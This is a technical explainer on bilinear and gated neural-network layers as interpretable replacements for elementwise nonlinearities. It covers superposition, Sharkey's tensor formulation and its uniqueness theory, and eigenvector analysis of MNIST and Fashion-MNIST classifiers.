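# Bilinear and gated layers as analyzable replacements for elementwise nonlinearities in neural networks

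## Why elementwise nonlinearities make weights hard to read

In a traditional neural-network layer, each hidden unit passes a linear function of the input through a fixed curve, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. A bilinear layer can replace this kind of layer, and each of its hidden units is the product of two linear functions of the input. Many current language models use gated layers, which also multiply two linear functions but pass one of them through a curve first. Interest in bilinear layers comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithms a trained network has learned. A network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine everything it computes, but researchers can rarely explain a network from its weights alone, and the curve is a large part of the reason.

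### MLP layers, with and without a gate

Most language models are transformers, which turn each token of a text (a word or piece of a word) into a vector. Each layer then adds its output to that vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions in the text. They alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which transform the vector at each position separately. MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters, according to *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023).

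An MLP layer first multiplies its input vector x by a matrix W, which gives a longer vector of hidden units, or neurons. It then applies a nonlinearity, and a second matrix P maps the result back to the original size. In the baseline model from *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020), x has 768 entries and each layer has 3,072 neurons. Without the nonlinearity, the layer would compute P(Wx), which is the same as multiplying x by the single matrix PW, so the neurons would add nothing. A ReLU layer computes P ReLU(Wx). ReLU is an elementwise nonlinearity because it acts on each neuron separately.

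A gated linear unit (GLU) has a second matrix V of the same shape as W. It applies a nonlinearity to Vx and multiplies the result by Wx entry by entry, an operation written ⊙. Shazeer compared several nonlinearities, as well as using none, which gives the bilinear layer. The formulas below leave out bias terms (added constants). The last two columns give the value of one neuron whose entry in Wx is 2, first when its entry in Vx is 3 and then when it is −3.

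| Layer | Formula | Neuron at Vx = 3 | Neuron at Vx = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | P ReLU(Wx) | 2 (no V) | 2 (no V) |
| GLU | P((Wx) ⊙ sigmoid(Vx)) | 1.91 | 0.09 |
| ReGLU | P((Wx) ⊙ ReLU(Vx)) | 6 | 0 |
| SwiGLU | P((Wx) ⊙ swish(Vx)) | 5.72 | −0.28 |
| Bilinear | P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)) | 6 | −6 |

In the gated layers, Wx supplies a value and the other factor scales it. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), lies between 0 and 1, so the gate in the original GLU can only shrink the value. ReGLU can set the value to zero or amplify it. SwiGLU uses swish(z) = z·sigmoid(z), which looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner and a shallow dip below zero. When the gate's input is large and positive, ReGLU, SwiGLU and the bilinear layer nearly agree. When it is negative, ReGLU outputs zero, SwiGLU outputs nearly zero, and the bilinear layer multiplies the value by the full negative input, which flips the value's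 sign.

Swapping W and V in a bilinear layer does not change the output, so there is no distinction between value and gate. Doubling x quadruples the output, whereas it only doubles the output of a ReLU layer without biases. Replacing x by −x leaves the bilinear layer's output unchanged. Gated and bilinear layers also have three matrices, while a ReLU layer has two. To compare them at the same number of parameters, Shazeer cut the number of neurons in the gated and bilinear layers from 3,072 to 2,048.

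### Features that share directions

Interpretability researchers describe what a layer computes in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "the last word was a negation". The term has no agreed formal definition. The working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations (the values the network computes on a given input), and that the feature's strength is how far the activation vector extends along that direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out this assumption at length.

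A 768-dimensional space has only 768 mutually orthogonal directions. Networks seem to represent more features than that by using directions that are not orthogonal, which is called superposition. For example, three features can share a plane as unit vectors 120 degrees apart. The dot product of the activation vector with a feature's vector measures that feature. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three measurements are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The two wrong values are interference, which is error in one feature's measurement caused by another active feature whose direction is not orthogonal to it. Applying a ReLU to all three measurements gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

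With two features active, the measurements are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so a ReLU picks out the correct pair, but at half strength. With all three active, the arrows cancel and nothing can be recovered. Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely active together. If each of the three is independently active on 5% of inputs, only about one in twenty of the inputs with any active feature has more than one. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data and found that purely linear networks never represented more features than they had dimensions. Networks with a ReLU at the output did so once the features were sparse enough, and for three equally important features in a plane, the best arrangement is the equilateral triangle just described. In these models, the nonlinearity makes superposition worthwhile as well as complicating the weights.

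Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. Suppose three features are arrows 120 degrees apart in a plane whose horizontal and vertical axes are two neurons. If the first arrow lies along the horizontal axis, the horizontal neuron has value 1 for the first feature and −1/2 for each of the others, so its value depends on all three. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity can have other causes. For example, if two features are at right angles to each other but 45 degrees from the neurons' axes, each neuron's value depends on both features even though the features don't interfere.

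### What the ReLU obscures

A neuron with weight 1 on input a and weight −1 on input b has the value ReLU(a − b). Raising b from 0 to 1 lowers that value by 1 if a is 1, by 0.3 if a is 0.3, and not at all if a is 0. The weight on b is −1 in every case, but the effect of changing b depends on a, so it can't be read from the weight alone.

Listing the effects of single inputs and pairs no longer describes the neuron correctly once it has a third input. Suppose we add an input c with weight 1, so that the neuron computes ReLU(a − b + c), and let each input be 0 or 1. The outputs with one or two inputs on determine every effect in the list: a and c contribute 1 each, b contributes 0 alone, the pairs (a, b) and (c, b) contribute −1 each, and the pair (a, c) contributes 0. With all three inputs on, these effects add up to 0, but the neuron's output is ReLU(1 − 1 + 1) = 1. Matching it requires a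 three-way term, a fourth input with weight 1 requires a four-way term, and the pattern continues with each such input. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2024) gives these higher-order interactions as one reason it is hard to trace a computation through an MLP layer.

By contrast, a bilinear neuron that multiplies (a − b) by a outputs a² − ab. The effect of b still depends on a, but the term −ab describes that dependence for all values of a and b, and no term involves more than two inputs. Summing many such neurons only sums their pair weights, so a whole bilinear layer can be written as one three-way array of numbers.

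Sharkey writes a full ReLU layer, ReLU(Wx), as m(x) ⊙ (Wx), where m(x) is a vector of ones and zeros that records which neurons are on. Once m(x) is known, the layer is an ordinary matrix that anyone can analyze, but finding m(x) requires computing the layer on x first. A layer with 3,072 neurons has 2^3072 conceivable on/off patterns. Geometry rules out many of them, but far too many remain to list. In a bilinear layer, m(x) is replaced by Vx, a linear function of the input. In a SwiGLU layer, it is replaced by swish(Vx), which is nonlinear, so the difficulty returns, though it looks milder.

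The weights of a ReLU layer determine its output exactly for any input, but they do not give a short list of separate contributions that holds for all inputs.

### Explaining activations, explaining weights

Because weights are hard to read, most researchers have worked from activations. They run the network on a large body of text, record the activations, and look for structure in them. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with one very wide hidden layer. Its first half turns an activation vector into a long list of feature strengths, and its second half rebuilds the vector as a sum of feature directions weighted by those strengths. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalizes having many features active at once. Because the list can be much longer than the vector, an SAE can separate features in superposition.

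Studying activations with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can miss a good deal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million features. The model's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The features an SAE finds also depend on the text it is trained on. SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining data generally lack good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat data have them.

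A more important gap for this subject is that a sparse autoencoder gives features before and after an MLP layer, but not the computation in between. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a hypothetical feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one input might show that this feature causes a later feature to activate. It would not show whether English surnames also activate the later feature, or whether there are texts where the surname feature is active and the later one is not, because the measured link runs through neurons whose on/off pattern is specific to that input.

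Dunefsky and colleagues addressed this problem by training a transcoder to stand in for the MLP layer. A transcoder is a much wider ReLU layer trained to reproduce the original layer's output from its input with few neurons active at a time. The influence of one transcoder feature on a later one is the product of the first feature's activation, which depends on the input, and a fixed dot product of two weight vectors. Using only the weights, they found that the tokens contributing most to one feature in GPT-2 small were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". In a blind comparison on another model, 41 of 50 transcoder features seemed interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder features.

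But this approach reads the transcoder's weights rather than the MLP's. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) objects that it circumvents the MLP layer entirely, and Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built an example where it fails. The original layer computes the absolute value of each input as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Olah trained a transcoder on data in which 5% of the examples were the same point, with its first three entries equal to 1 and the rest 0. The transcoder developed a feature, with no counterpart in the original layer, that detects this point and outputs the memorized answer. Adding a training term that matched the two layers' derivatives mostly removed the false feature.

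That toy problem shows that this can happen, but not how often. Still, the same worry applies to the larger systems built on this idea. *Circuit Tracing* describes a "replacement model" in which cross-layer transcoders replace the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model. A later paper, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, shows in a small Boolean model that such transcoders can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations that produces the same behavior.

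Some researchers now think the field gave up on neurons too early. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another model's expert layers (MLP layers that process only some of the tokens) at every step, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Researchers disagree about how far these results extend to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same loss limit to 23 open models and found that the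 number of neurons needed per token rises with model size, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest.

Polysemantic neurons may be a smaller obstacle than the field assumed, but the nonlinearity is still an obstacle. Which activations count as weak differs from token to token, and finding out requires running the model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced subject-verb agreement in a Llama model to only about 200 neurons. To assign credit among the neurons, they froze the sigmoid part of each swish at its value on the input under study, which makes the layer easier to analyze, but only for that input.

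Weight-based interpretability starts from the parameters, so in principle its explanations cover every input, including ones that no dataset contains, and describe the network itself rather than a trained copy. But unlike the activations used to train an SAE, weights do not show which inputs occur, so a large weight between two features may be irrelevant because the two are never active together. Weights are also not unique. Olah notes that one can reorder a layer's neurons, or scale up their input weights and scale down their output weights to match, without changing what the layer computes. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) therefore uses activations to choose among the many possible ways of splitting up a weight matrix. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also splits up the parameters, and judges the parts by how few of them the network needs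 on any given piece of data. Pearce and colleagues likewise combine the two approaches when they study a language model, taking features from SAEs and using the bilinear weights to work out how the layer connects them.

Whether bilinear layers are worth using depends on two open questions. The first is whether features are superposed differently when the nonlinearity is a product. A ReLU turns the −1/2 readings in the three-arrow picture into zeros, while a neuron that squares its reading turns them into 1/4, which is smaller in magnitude but still nonzero, and now positive. The second is whether near-equal performance makes reading weights practical. Bilinear layers perform almost as well as SwiGLU in the published language-model comparisons, but the models people use today were not built with them, and readable weights are of little use if nobody trains the networks that have them.

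## Sharkey's proposal: a layer written as a tensor

In 2023, Lee Sharkey, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, proposed bilinear layers as a tool for interpretability. Sharkey's short theoretical note, which has no experiments, builds on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 Transformer Circuits Thread paper by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues. That paper wrote small transformers as sums of paths from input tokens to output, which helped researchers find induction heads (attention heads that continue a repeated sequence). But the method worked only for transformers without MLP layers, because nobody could expand the MLP's nonlinearity like this. Elhage and colleagues called this a major weakness. Sharkey pointed out that if the MLP layer is bilinear, it can be expanded too.

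### From three matrices to one array

Each neuron of a bilinear layer is a product of two sums. For neuron i, multiplying them out gives

(Σ_j W_ij x_j)(Σ_k V_ik x_k) = Σ_j Σ_k W_ij V_ik x_j x_k.

The value of neuron i, (Wx)_i (Vx)_i, expands into a sum with one term for every ordered pair of input components. The term for the pair (j, k) is the product x_j x_k with weight B_ijk = W_ij V_ik. These weights form a three-way array with one index for the neuron and two for the input components. The neuron's value is linear in the products x_j x_k, though not in x, and the weights are the same for every input vector x.

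The down-projection P only takes weighted sums of neurons, so it fits into the same array. The weight of the pair (j, k) in output o is

T_ojk = Σ_i P_oi W_ij V_ik.

This is the bilinear tensor of the whole layer. Sharkey keeps P outside the tensor, while Pearce and colleagues usually multiply it in, which has the advantage of removing the neurons from the description.

A layer with two inputs, a and b, shows why that can help. One neuron computes (a − b)·a, the other computes (a + b)·b, and the output is their sum.

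| Input from W, input from V | Neuron (a − b)·a | Neuron (a + b)·b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a, b | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b, a | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| b, b | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The neurons compute a² − ab and ab + b², so each mixes the two inputs. The ab terms cancel in the output, a² + b², so someone reading the neurons one at a time would find an interaction between a and b that the layer as a whole does not have.

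The tensor is much larger than the matrices it comes from. At width 512 with 2,048 neurons, it has 512³ entries, or about 134 million, while W, V and P together have about 3.1 million. At width 4,096, which is common in language models with several billion parameters, it would have 69 billion. There is seldom a reason to build all of it. To study one output direction u, one can weight each neuron's matrix of pair weights by how much that neuron contributes to u, then add the weighted matrices to get a single 512 × 512 matrix.

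The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that a layer with a nonlinear activation has no such tensor. One can stack the three matrices of a SwiGLU layer into a three-way array, but one index then only identifies which matrix an entry came from and plays no part in the computation.

### Only the symmetric part matters

In the table, the pair (a, b) has weight 1 in the output and the pair (b, a) has weight −1. Both multiply the same product ab, so they cancel. In general, only the sum T_ojk + T_okj affects the output, and one can replace both entries by their average:

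S_ojk = ½(T_ojk + T_okj) = ½ Σ_i P_oi (W_ij V_ik + V_ij W_ik).

Symmetrizing removes the antisymmetric part of each slice, which changes sign when j and k are swapped and contributes zero for every input. In the example, the output's slice becomes the identity matrix, with 1 for (a, a) and (b, b) and 0 elsewhere. Sharkey uses the unsymmetrized tensor. Pearce and colleagues symmetrize each slice, which gives it the real eigenvalues and orthogonal eigenvectors that their analysis of image classifiers relies on. At width 512, symmetrizing leaves about 67 million distinct entries.

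The layer's function determines all of these entries. If input j is 1 and the rest are 0, output o equals S_ojj. If inputs j and k are both 1 and the rest are 0, it equals S_ojj + S_okk + 2S_ojk, so subtracting the two single-input results and halving gives S_ojk. At width 512, someone without access to the weights could recover the whole symmetrized tensor by running the layer on 131,328 inputs. This is a case of polarization, a correspondence between polynomials and symmetric tensors. It follows that two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetrized tensors are equal, as Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues note in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026). The unsymmetrized tensors can differ. For example, a layer with the neurons a·a and b·b also outputs a² + b², but its weights for (a, b) and (b, a) are both 0.

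### Biases

If the layer adds a bias vector b to Wx and another, c, to Vx, the product becomes

(Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c) = Wx ⊙ Vx + c ⊙ Wx + b ⊙ Vx + b ⊙ c.

The first term is the pairwise part from before, the next two are linear in x, and the last is constant. So biases let a bilinear layer do things it otherwise can't, such as responding differently to x and −x. With V = 0 and every entry of c equal to 1, the layer computes Wx + b.

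The same kind of tensor can include biases if the input gets an extra entry that always equals 1, and b and c are added to W and V as extra columns. Each linear term is then an interaction between an ordinary input and the constant 1. For example, (a + 2)(b + 3) = ab + 3a + 2b + 6, so in the symmetrized slice the pairs (a, 1), (b, 1) and (1, 1) have weights 1.5, 1 and 6. The 2021 framework handles biases the same way. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models because this did not harm performance.

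### Why a product is easier to take apart than a ReLU

Sharkey's argument about interpretability concerns the on/off vector m(x) in m(x) ⊙ (Wx), which the note calls the modifier vector. More generally, for any elementwise nonlinearity σ, its entries are

m(x)_i = σ(Wx)_i / (Wx)_i.

Sharkey objects that this is circular: the numerator is the very output that m(x) was supposed to explain.

For a ReLU that overstates the problem a little, because the sign of (Wx)_i is enough to tell whether the neuron is on. But the sign depends on all the active features together. Suppose one feature adds 1 to a neuron's input and another adds −0.5. The first alone turns the neuron on, the second alone leaves it off, and with both active the neuron is on. If the second feature adds −2 instead, it still leaves the neuron off when alone, but now the neuron is off when both are active. So we can't predict the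 features' combined effect on m(x) just from knowing what each does on its own.

In a bilinear layer, the modifier vector m(x) is Vx, so one can work out each feature's effect on it separately and add the results, for any number of features at any strengths. If the two features add 1 and −2 to an entry of Vx, together they add −1.

Sharkey uses this to distinguish three degrees of nonlinearity, according to how one input feature's contribution to an output depends on the other features:

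- In a linear layer, the contribution does not depend on the other features.
- In an additively pairwise nonlinear layer, it is a sum of terms, each of which involves the feature and one other active feature (or the feature and itself).
- In a fully nonlinear layer, it depends on all the active features in a way that no such sum can express.

Sharkey says the list is not exhaustive, and states without proof that standard MLP layers are fully nonlinear. The neuron ReLU(a − b + c) shows that they can be, because matching its outputs requires a term that involves all three inputs.

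The proof that bilinear layers are additively pairwise is short. Write the input as a sum of feature directions d_r with strengths a_r, so that x = Σ_r a_r d_r. Both W and V are linear, so

P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)) = Σ_r Σ_s a_r a_s P((Wd_r) ⊙ (Vd_s)).

Each term involves two features, and the weights and feature directions determine everything in it except the features' strengths. Two active features give four terms, one for each feature with itself and two for the features with each other. Symmetrizing merges the last two into one.

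The result holds for features in superposition, because the derivation does not require the directions to be orthogonal or the features to be fewer than the dimensions. However, the features must sum exactly to x. Features from a sparse autoencoder leave a remainder, which interacts with itself and with every active feature, adding terms that no feature accounts for.

The number of pairwise interactions can be large. With 50 active features, an output is a sum of 50 self-interactions and 1,225 interactions between different features. A dictionary of 10,000 features has about 50 million possible interactions for each output. Sharkey grants that people may have to concentrate on the largest coefficients, as they would with any large matrix, and assumes that they can make sense of linear maps of almost any size. If they can't, he argues, mechanistic interpretability would fail even for large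 linear regressions.

### Paths through a one-layer transformer

The same expansion lets Sharkey write out a transformer with one attention layer followed by one bilinear MLP layer. At a given position, the MLP layer's input is the embedding e of the current token plus a vector r_h from each attention head h. To compute r_h, the head multiplies the embedding of each token so far by a fixed matrix, then sums the results using its attention pattern as the weights.

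Substituting e + Σ_h r_h into both factors of the product gives four kinds of term. The last column shows the number of terms of each kind for a layer with 12 heads.

| Term | What it combines | Number |
|---|---|---|
| P((We) ⊙ (Ve)) | The current token with itself | 1 |
| P((Wr_h) ⊙ (Ve)) | A head's output through W, the current token through V | 12 |
| P((We) ⊙ (Vr_h)) | The current token through W, a head's output through V | 12 |
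| P((Wr_h) ⊙ (Vr_g)) | Two heads' outputs, or one head's output with itself | 144 |

The term for the current token alone is a lookup table. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it holds 50,000 vectors, which can be computed from the weights alone. The terms with one head combine the current token with tokens that the head attends to. For example, if the current token is "bank" and a head has brought in "river", these terms can produce an output that neither word would produce alone. The two rows with one head differ only in which factor goes through W and which through V, so symmetrizing merges them. The terms with two heads can combine two earlier tokens with no contribution from the current one.

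The model's full output is the sum of these terms and those from the paths that skip the MLP layer, one directly from the embedding and one through each head. In a ReLU model, by contrast, one can't isolate the current token's contribution to the MLP output, because the heads' outputs change which neurons are active.

The expansion has two gaps. First, the attention patterns still depend on the input through a softmax, a nonlinear function that turns scores into numbers that sum to 1. The formula gives fixed weights for pairs of tokens, but how much each pair counts in a given text depends on the attention patterns computed from that text.

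Second, most transformers normalize the vector before each MLP layer. The 2021 framework and Sharkey's formula both omit this step. The omission has a limited effect for a bilinear layer without biases. A common form of normalization divides the vector by its root-mean-square size (any fixed rescaling of the entries can be folded into W and V). This divides both factors of the product by the same number, so all the terms at that position keep their relative sizes.

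Sharkey leaves the formulas for two or more layers to the reader as "lengthy exercises". The formulas get long quickly because a second bilinear layer multiplies pairs of terms that are already products of pairs.

### Are the neurons unique?

In the formula T_ojk = Σ_i P_oi W_ij V_ik, each neuron i contributes a rank-one tensor P_oi W_ij V_ik, meaning that every entry is a product of three numbers, one for each index. The tensor for a layer with 2,048 neurons is therefore a sum of 2,048 rank-one tensors. Such a sum is called a CP (canonical polyadic) decomposition, though strictly the name applies only when no shorter sum gives the same tensor. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025) describes an earlier use of CP decompositions in factorization machines, which use them to represent interactions between input features with fewer parameters.

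If a different set of 2,048 neurons gave the same tensor, the trained network's own neurons would be one of several equally good ways to divide up the computation. Matrices normally have this ambiguity, since a matrix of rank two or more can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways. Three-way tensors often allow less freedom in how they are decomposed.

The best-known result is Kruskal's theorem, which Domanov and De Lathauwer (2014) state in *Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL*. Let k_W be the largest number such that any k_W of the neurons' weight vectors in W are linearly independent, and define k_V and k_P in the same way. The decomposition into R terms is unique, apart from the order of the terms and the scaling of the vectors within each, if

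R ≤ (k_P + k_W + k_V − 2)/2.

At width 512, at most 512 vectors can be linearly independent, so the right-hand side is at most (3 × 512 − 2)/2 = 767, and so a layer with 2,048 neurons fails the condition whatever its weights are. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the layer's decomposition may still be unique.

Later results cover generic tensors, meaning all choices of weights except a set of measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero chance of being an exception. Chiantini and Ottaviani (2011), in *On generic identifiability of 3-tensors of small rank*, proved a bound that for a 512 × 512 × 512 tensor comes to 65,536 terms, 32 times the number of neurons here. They worked with complex numbers, but Domanov and De Lathauwer list the same bound for real ones.

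That answers the question if we have the tensor T, but the function determines only the symmetrized tensor S. Symmetrizing turns a neuron's matrix of pair weights into ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ), where w and v are the neuron's weight vectors. This matrix has rank two unless w and v are parallel, so the neuron's term is no longer a rank-one tensor and the bound above does not apply.

With a single output, the decomposition into neurons is not unique. For example, a² + b² equals both a·a + b·b and ½(a + b)² + ½(a − b)², so two different pairs of neurons compute it. More outputs make this kind of substitution harder, because all 512 slices must be mixtures of the same 2,048 neuron matrices. The number of unknowns also suggests this, since each neuron has only 1,534 free numbers (three vectors of 512 entries, less two for rescaling), and the layer's total of about 3.1 million must match 67 million entries.

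Domanov and De Lathauwer (2018), in *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor*, study sums of blocks like these, but at this width their general bounds cover at most 512 terms. A more general theorem in *Nondefectivity of invariant secant varieties* (Blomenhofer and Casarotti, 2023) covers more terms. It applies to sums of elements from any family with enough symmetry, including the symmetrized neurons. Its bound is the dimension of the space divided by the number of free parameters per term, minus the number of free parameters per term, which here is 67,239,936/1,534 − 1,534, or about 42,299. Combined with a uniqueness criterion the paper quotes from Massarenti and Mella, this gives generic uniqueness for up to 42,298 neurons. So for almost all weights at this size, the function alone determines the 2,048 neurons, apart from their order, their scaling, and which of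 the two vectors belongs to W and which to V.

Trained weights are not random, though, and a network might learn some of the exceptions. For example, if two neurons share the vector v and compute (w₁·x)(v·x) and (w₂·x)(v·x), we can replace w₁ and w₂ with other linear combinations of the two and adjust P so that the function stays the same. A layer that uses one direction to control several neurons would have this structure. The theorem also covers only exact equality, so it doesn't rule out a very different set of neurons that computes nearly the same function, which may matter more in practice. A uniquely determined neuron can also still be polysemantic.

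### Explaining how features are built

The tensor form, the pairwise sum and the path expansion are exact. Sharkey's larger hope, which the note describes as more speculative, is that one might understand how a layer constructs features from a smaller set of parts, without examining every feature it can produce. This responds to the worry that a network might represent a number of features exponential in its number of neurons, which nobody had observed but which would make it hopeless to list them all. The hope relies on an analogy Olah draws in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* between a network's parameters and a compiled program. People can understand a program from its code even if it has exponentially many possible inputs.

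The parts would be "default output features", taken from one of the two matrices, and "modifier features", taken from the other. These features could be the matrices' singular vectors, the directions along which a matrix stretches its inputs most. Sharkey concedes that any choice of features is somewhat arbitrary, but thinks that statistically independent directions in the activations may work better than singular vectors, since they tend to be active less often.

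The symmetry of the layer makes this problem worse than the note suggests. Swapping any neuron's row of W with its row of V leaves the layer's function unchanged. But doing this for half of the neurons generally changes the singular vectors of both matrices, as well as the independent directions. So two layers that compute the same function could have different default and modifier features, depending on how their weights are arranged.

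Sharkey also lists ways to decide what to study first. One is to look at the tensor's largest entries, but this is risky before symmetrizing because a large positive entry can cancel against a large negative one. Another is to look at the default output features that each input feature modifies most, prioritizing pairs of features that often occur together. A third is higher-order singular value decomposition, the tensor version of the usual method for finding a matrix's most important directions.

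Pearce and colleagues, including Sharkey, used a simple form of the third suggestion for cases where no meaningful output directions are available in advance. Most of their analysis starts from known output directions, which in language models come from sparse autoencoders. They can then use the weights to explain how the layer computes each feature, but they still have to identify the features first, which is the step Sharkey hoped to avoid.

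The note ends with further hopes of comparing circuits across models, predicting behavior without running the model, and analyzing how bilinear networks learn. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues have since pursued the first, with a measure that compares two networks through their symmetrized tensors.

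## Image classifiers read from their weights

Pearce and colleagues tried Sharkey's proposal on small image classifiers, where a direction in the input can be viewed as a picture. They used MNIST, a set of 70,000 grayscale images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format but shows ten kinds of clothing. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so it is a vector y of 784 numbers.

The standard model multiplies the input y by an embedding matrix E to get a vector x with 512 entries, then passes x through a bilinear layer with 512 neurons and no biases. The matrix P turns the neurons' outputs into ten class scores, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. So apart from the embedding, the network is one bilinear tensor with ten slices.

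### From a score to its eigenvectors

The method starts with a choice of output direction u. For the digit 5, u just picks out the score for 5. Adding up the symmetrized slices, weighted by the entries of u, gives the interaction matrix Q. The score is then xᵀQx, which is the sum of Q_jk x_j x_k over all pairs of entries. Q has 131,328 distinct entries, too many to read one by one. An eigendecomposition replaces them with at most 512 terms:

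xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (v_i·x)².

The eigenvectors v_i are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and the eigenvalues λ_i are real numbers. Each term is λ_i times the square of x's component along v_i. Terms with positive eigenvalues can only raise the score, and terms with negative eigenvalues can only lower it. Each term involves only one eigenvector, so the eigenvectors' contributions add up.

The sum over all the terms is exact. Keeping only the k eigenvalues of largest magnitude gives the closest rank-k approximation to Q. If a few eigenvalues are much larger in magnitude than the rest, Q is approximately low-rank and a few pictures may explain most of the score. But this closeness is measured over the entries of Q, which treats all input directions alike. Real images lie mostly along certain directions, so a truncated model's accuracy still has to be tested on them.

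### One AND, two eigenvectors

The smallest interesting example is the product x₁x₂, which computes AND when both inputs are 0 or 1. Its interaction matrix has zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the other two places. The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue ½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½, so

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

| x₁ | x₂ | Positive term | Negative term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
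| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both eigenvectors mix the two inputs, and neither computes AND alone. The positive term responds a little when only one input is on, and the negative term cancels that response. Someone who looked only at the positive eigenvector would wrongly conclude that x₁ alone raises the output. The same split occurs in any single neuron whose two weight vectors are not parallel, because its interaction matrix has exactly one positive and one negative eigenvalue.

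The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, because (v·x)² and (−v·x)² are equal. If a picture of an eigenvector shows positive entries in blue and negative ones in red, swapping the colors doesn't change the square. An image that overlaps mostly with either the blue or the red region gives a large square, and one that overlaps both equally gives zero. Pearce and colleagues compare this to XOR. For the eigenvector (1, −1)/√2 the comparison is exact up to scale, because the square is ½ when exactly one input is on and 0 when neither or both are.

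*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, a later paper by Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), describes the geometry of quadratic features. The points where a single square has a given value form two parallel planes, one on each side of the origin. For a sum of squares they form an ellipsoid, and for a difference of squares they form a hyperboloid. The AND above is a difference of squares, so the curve x₁x₂ = 1 is a hyperbola. A ReLU feature, by contrast, is active on one side of a single plane. These quadratic features all have the same value at x and −x, but this matters little on MNIST, where pixel values are never negative and the negative of an image is therefore never an input.

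### Strokes, edges and counterevidence

Since v·x = v·(Ey) = (Eᵀv)·y, the vector Eᵀv gives each pixel's weight for an eigenvector v and can be displayed as a 28 × 28 picture. For MNIST, the top positive eigenvector of each class usually emphasizes a curve specific to that digit or looks like a typical example of it. For Fashion-MNIST, the top eigenvectors are mostly local edge detectors. The one for trousers, for example, is concentrated on the gap between the legs. Edge detection uses both colors in the picture because an edge has a bright side and a dark side, in either order.

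For the digit 5, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues are clearly different from zero. The first two positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top, at slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors are harder to interpret, but they generally match evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right where the horizontal stroke should be. They matter about as much as the positive ones, since the most negative eigenvalue is −0.18 and the largest positive one is 0.14. For the digit 4, the top negative eigenvector matches a pattern that would turn the 4 into a 9.

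The decomposition can also explain single predictions. Pearce and colleagues examined a badly drawn 5 that the model classified correctly. The positive terms for 5, 6 and 8 were about equal, but 5 scored highest because its negative terms were by far the weakest. They also examined a 2 that the model misclassified as a 7. Its flat top and steep diagonal matched the top eigenvector for 7 better than the ones for 2, which respond to more curved strokes.

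However, the pictures can mislead when read separately. *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier workshop paper by three of the same authors, looked up which images activated each eigenvector most. For the top positive eigenvector of the digit 1, the three strongest images were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector detects horizontal lines in the middle of the image, so it probably cancels the response to 4s, much as the negative term does in the AND.

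### How stable and how few

The eigenvectors are more useful for explaining how such networks recognize digits if they recur across training runs. Pearce and colleagues trained five models at each of six widths, from 30 to 1,000, and compared eigenvectors of the same rank. The top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between runs, depending on the width, and wider models generally had more similar eigenvectors. Two random directions in 784 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude, but a fairer baseline would be higher because all digits occupy the middle of the image.

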